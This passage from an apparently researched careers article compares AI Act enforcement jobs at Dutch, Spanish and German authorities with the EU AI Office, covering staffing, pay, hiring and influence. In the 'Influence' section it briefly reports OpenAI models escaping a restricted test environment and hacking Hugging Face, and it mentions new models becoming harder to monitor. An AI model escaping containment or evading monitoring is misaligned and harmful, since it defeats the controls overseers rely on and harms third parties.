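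### The Netherlands: ten authorities and a draft law

The Dutch plans are less advanced. The draft law of April 2026 would make ten sectoral bodies both market surveillance and notifying authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), would coordinate the others. The RDI would also be the single point of contact. The ten include two financial supervisors, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM) and De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank.

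This was still a draft on 17 June 2026. A Dutch bill normally goes to the Council of State for advice and then needs the approval of both houses of parliament, so applicants may want to check its progress. The bodies can recruit before it becomes law. AESIA ran its whole competition before Spain's designation was finished. The AP and the RDI have already published joint recommendations on how to organise the supervision.

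Of the two coordinators, the AP would probably suit lawyers and people with experience in fundamental rights, while the RDI would probably suit engineers. The AP is the natural candidate to supervise AI used by the police and in migration and justice, where the supervisor has to be independent. Since 2023 it has also had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms, so its AI work does not depend entirely on the new law. The RDI supervises telecommunications and radio equipment, and its inspectors are used to testing products. As the single point of contact, it would also need people to deal with the Commission and other countries.

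It is unclear how many people either body will hire. The Institute's overview gives no staff or budget figures for them. The best places to look are the explanatory memorandum to the bill and the budgets of the responsible ministries. Given the German experience, applicants may want to check both how many posts a body says it needs and how many it has received.

The AP and the RDI use the central government's collective agreement, with its general pay scales, while the AFM and the central bank set their own pay and conditions. The central government's job site, Werken voor Nederland, lists vacancies at many public bodies. A Dutch advert may not mention the AI Act in its title either, so useful search terms include *toezichthouder* (supervisor), *inspecteur* and *algoritmes*. Most of these jobs will probably require good Dutch, and public employers in the Netherlands commonly ask for a certificate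 of good conduct. Security screening is more likely for work on police systems or critical infrastructure, and the advert should state whether a post requires it.

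## How national posts compare with the AI Office

*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* is anonymous career advice published in February 2024, before the AI Act became law, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their work and money. It ranked the AI Office first, as "overall the largest opportunity for impact", and national authorities second. Its two sentences on national authorities said they were expected to play "an enormous role" in enforcement and named one, the Dutch data protection authority (AP).

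The author recommended national authorities for their influence and did not claim that jobs there would be easier to get than jobs at the Commission. If anything, the author expected the Commission to struggle to hire, because it would pay about $3,000 after tax (presumably per month), far less than tech companies.

The case for working at a national authority has weakened since then. The Digital Omnibus moved some enforcement to Brussels and postponed the high-risk rules, which will make up most of the national authorities' work. Under the Dutch draft law, the AP would be one of ten supervisors and would share the coordinating role. The AI Office now has more than the 100 people the author expected.

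### Jobs at the AI Office

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). About half worked in two of those teams, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the safety team at over 40 in a parliamentary reply (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of that team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

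The Commission hopes to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027. They would be contract agents, who are fixed-term employees, as distinct from permanent officials. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call from July, invited applications for four profiles:

- **Technology specialists:** ten kinds of background, including model evaluation, AI security, auditing, computing infrastructure and forecasting
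- **Legal officers:** a law degree and two years' relevant experience with a master's, or three with a bachelor's
- **Operations specialists:** experience in coordination, project management or administrative procedures
- **Paralegals:** a post-secondary diploma and two years' relevant experience

AI Office contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also pass CAST, the EU's multiple-choice test for contract staff, but they could apply before passing it by registering in the CAST database and filling in a form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a test or an interview. AESIA instead examined all applicants before it looked at their experience.

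The call has closed, but anyone who wants to be ready for the next one can register in the CAST database at any time and sign up for the AI Office's vacancy updates.

Press coverage may have made these jobs look more certain than they are. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts and that they depended on the 2027 EU budget. The call supports Soares's account, since it makes recruitment conditional on both the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and allows for postponement or cancellation. The 38 posts and the 40 jobs probably largely overlap.

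The European Parliament gave final approval to the 2027 budget on 25 November 2026, according to Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027*. The budget totals €199.7 billion in commitments, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether negotiators kept the 38 posts at the AI Office. Applicants can ask the office's recruitment team.

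### Are national posts less competitive?

A post can be less competitive because fewer people apply or because fewer are eligible. Competition also depends on the number of posts, and an authority can hire only for those it can fund.

There is too little evidence to compare the number of applicants per post. The AI Office does not seem to have published a total for its own calls. Euronews (2025) reported in May 2025 that dozens of people had applied to be its lead scientific adviser, but one senior post is weak evidence about the others. The EU's 2026 competition for graduates attracted more than 170,000 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AD5 graduates* (2026). It had 1,490 places, according to Table.Media's *Administrator competition* (2026), which makes about 114 applicants per place. That ratio can't stand in for the AI Office's, because the competition recruits permanent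 officials for the whole EU civil service and contract agents at the AI Office do not go through it.

The Spanish figures are better, but they cover only the candidates left after the exam and the document check. At that stage, AESIA had about four candidates per open graduate post and fewer than two per IT post. No count at the same stage exists for Brussels, where most applicants may never sit a test.

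The requirements make a clearer difference. Engineers from any of the 27 member states can apply to the AI Office if they have good English. Few of them could pass AESIA's exam on Spanish administrative law, and most could not work in German or Dutch. National posts therefore have far fewer possible applicants, which helps people who speak the language well and know something about the country's administration. The same requirements make the job harder to get for everyone else, even with fewer rivals.

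Unlike the AI Office, AESIA and German public employers do not generally limit contract posts to EU citizens. A Brazilian data scientist living in Madrid, for example, could apply to AESIA but not to the AI Office.

An EU citizen's nationality may slightly affect their chances of getting a job at the AI Office in Brussels. A July 2026 vacancy notice from the office's parent department (European Commission, 2026) lists 14 under-represented member states, including Germany and the Netherlands but not Spain. In the notice, the Commission rules out reserved posts and promises to recruit on merit, so a German applicant can expect a slight advantage at most.

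Location narrows the pool of candidates for both the AI Office and the national authorities. In autumn 2025 Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told the AI news site Transformer that in-demand European AI experts often moved to the United States or chose hubs such as Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels. They may be no keener to move to A Coruña or Bonn, where the Spanish and German authorities are based.

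Funding is uncertain in Brussels and in most capitals. AESIA had money for 19 posts and filled 15. Germany has estimated the Bundesnetzagentur's staffing needs but has not yet funded the posts, and the Dutch numbers are unknown. The 40 possible jobs in Brussels and the 45 possible posts in Germany are still only plans.

The common advice is therefore plausible for a Spanish-speaking engineer with several years' experience. It is unproven for generalists, and AESIA's graduate posts are evidence against it in their case.

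### Why a shortage of staff need not mean vacancies

People who give this advice can cite many reports that national authorities lack staff. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft parts of the Act, said in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) also reports his view that countries were already struggling to fund their data protection agencies and were losing technical staff to tech companies. Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years, until 2027 or 2028, to build up their capacity. He doubted that governments in a budget crisis would put AI regulation ahead of public services.

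Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that in March 2026 national officials named capacity constraints among the obstacles to consistent enforcement and saw no quick fix. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission still reminded readers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on governments giving their authorities adequate resources.

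The EU AI Act Newsletter adds little about national staffing. In October 2026 Uuk summarised a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act. His summary gave a headcount only for the AI safety unit in Brussels, which had about 40 people.

These reports are credible, but they describe two different problems. An authority that has money but too few suitable candidates, like AESIA, has vacancies. An authority without money, as the Bundesnetzagentur may be, can be badly short of staff yet have no vacancies. Zenner described both problems and put the lack of money first.

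Before a national authority advertises AI Act jobs, the country has to choose the authority, its parliament has to fund the posts, and the authority has to decide against moving its own people into them. Many countries were still at the first step in 2025. Kroet, in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight*, found that in at least half of the member states it was still unclear which authority would be responsible. An authority that didn't yet know whether it would be chosen could hardly advertise for AI Act staff, however many it was going to need.

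Staff who leave for better-paid jobs in the private sector create vacancies, but their successors get the same pay they did. High turnover may suit someone who wants a few years' experience, but it is less attractive to someone who hopes to learn from experienced colleagues.

An applicant may be able to find out which problem a particular authority has. In its June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked every government to report by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' money and staff and to assess whether these were adequate. An applicant can ask the responsible ministry for that report, with a freedom of information request if necessary, and compare it with the current budget.

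### Brussels has struggled to hire too

The AI Office's record suggests that it has been short of excellent candidates, at least for technical and senior posts, so national posts may not be easier to get. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but by July 2026 it had 145. Some staff will have left in the meantime, and at least two had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

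Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute and writes the newsletter, told Transformer that it was "concerning that hiring is taking so long". Potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. He also found it hard to understand why the office was so much less ambitious than the British institute, which had about 250 staff. His employer donates to Transformer's publisher and campaigns for strong AI rules, but the vacancies support his complaint about slow hiring. The AI safety unit still had no head then. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until August 2026.

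A post may be empty because competition is low, or because the AI Office wants unusual expertise and rejects most applicants. It has hired some very strong people, including researchers from Oxford and Google. A typical applicant could face both a high bar and a slow process.

The office will probably need more people for years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament whom Zenner advises, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. These units had 72 people in July 2026 and would have about 110 after the planned hiring. Both recommendations are estimates of need, and the EU, like Germany, still has to fund the posts.

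### Pay, job security and speed

The table compares the AI Office with AESIA, whose records cover all four points. The AI Office's pay range comes from job adverts that Transformer looked at in 2025, some of which may have been for more senior posts than those in the 2026 call.

| | AI Office | AESIA, permanent contract staff |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $55,000 to $120,000 | €73,440 or €91,800 |
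| Tax on salary | EU tax, no national tax | Spanish income tax |
| Job security | One year, extendable to six in total | Permanent, after six months' probation |
| Time from call to start | About 5 to 17 months (plan for the 2026 call) | 16 months |

Both AESIA salaries fall within the AI Office's range, which is about €46,500 to €101,500 at the exchange rate Transformer used. AESIA pays €73,440 even to graduates with six months' experience, who would probably start near the bottom of the range in Brussels. But a senior specialist may earn more at the AI Office, especially after tax. Some staff also qualify for an expatriation allowance, according to the European Commission's notice for an earlier call. Living in A Coruña is probably cheaper than living in Brussels.

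AESIA's salaries are no guide to other national authorities, so applicants there should look up the grade in the advert.

The difference in job security is larger. A contract agent who joins the AI Office in 2027 has to leave that contract by 2033, and could have to leave after a year. To stay in the EU civil service permanently, they would usually have to pass a competition for officials. The 170,000 applicants matter only at that stage, not for getting the first contract.

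National authorities and the AI Office both hire slowly, though the AI Office's planned timeline can be shorter. For its December 2024 call, the Office planned interviews in early 2025 and start dates from spring, but Uuk's complaint came after that round. A candidate can apply to the AI Office while studying for a national exam, since an expression of interest takes little preparation and does not oblige anyone to accept a job.

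### Influence

The AI Office is a better place to work than a national authority for influencing the most advanced models. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The safety unit has only about 40 people, so one good hire could make a noticeable difference to this work.

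National staff deal with AI systems already in use and with prohibited practices, mostly where the AI Office is not in charge. Their influence on the developers of the largest models is indirect. They can ask the Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains. Companies that build on a model can also complain, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks. The Commission also seems to expect some joint investigations with member states, since the 2026 call lists them among the technology specialists' possible tasks.

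A national authority may also have influence through its country's seat on the AI Board, but someone from outside the authority may hold that seat. Kroet found that most countries sent ministry officials to the Board's meeting in March 2025, and only a handful sent regulators. Most countries had not yet named their authorities, so the proportion has probably changed.

Someone who cares most about extreme risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, has a strong reason to prefer the AI Office. The Act addresses these risks mainly through duties on the providers of the most capable models, and no national authority can order such a provider to make a model safer. A national inspector could do excellent work on CV-screening tools, for example, without affecting these risks.

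The AI Office's reach has limits, though. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarised, this is a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In a later open letter, Pour Demain and other organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A job in Brussels gives someone a chance to influence frontier developers, but the law or the Commission's leadership may prevent them from using it.

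The best argument for starting at a national authority is that few people have ever enforced rules on AI, and the skill is transferable. An inspector learns to request the right documents, test a system and write a decision that survives a court challenge. The AI Office needs people who can do this with much larger companies. Its 2026 recruitment call lists market surveillance experience as an asset for technology specialists and legal officers.

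Under the call, legal officers must also have hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, assessments, audits or investigations, either in a public authority or on the companies' side. A lawyer with a master's degree could meet this requirement after two years of suitable work at a market surveillance authority, a competition authority or a law firm.

The argument is weaker for engineers. Experience at a national authority is an asset but not a requirement, so someone who already evaluates frontier models could apply to the AI Office directly. Two years of testing recruitment software would probably add less to their application than two more years of testing frontier models. The delay to the high-risk rules also means that anyone who joins a national authority in early 2027 may have few finished cases to show the AI Office before 2029.
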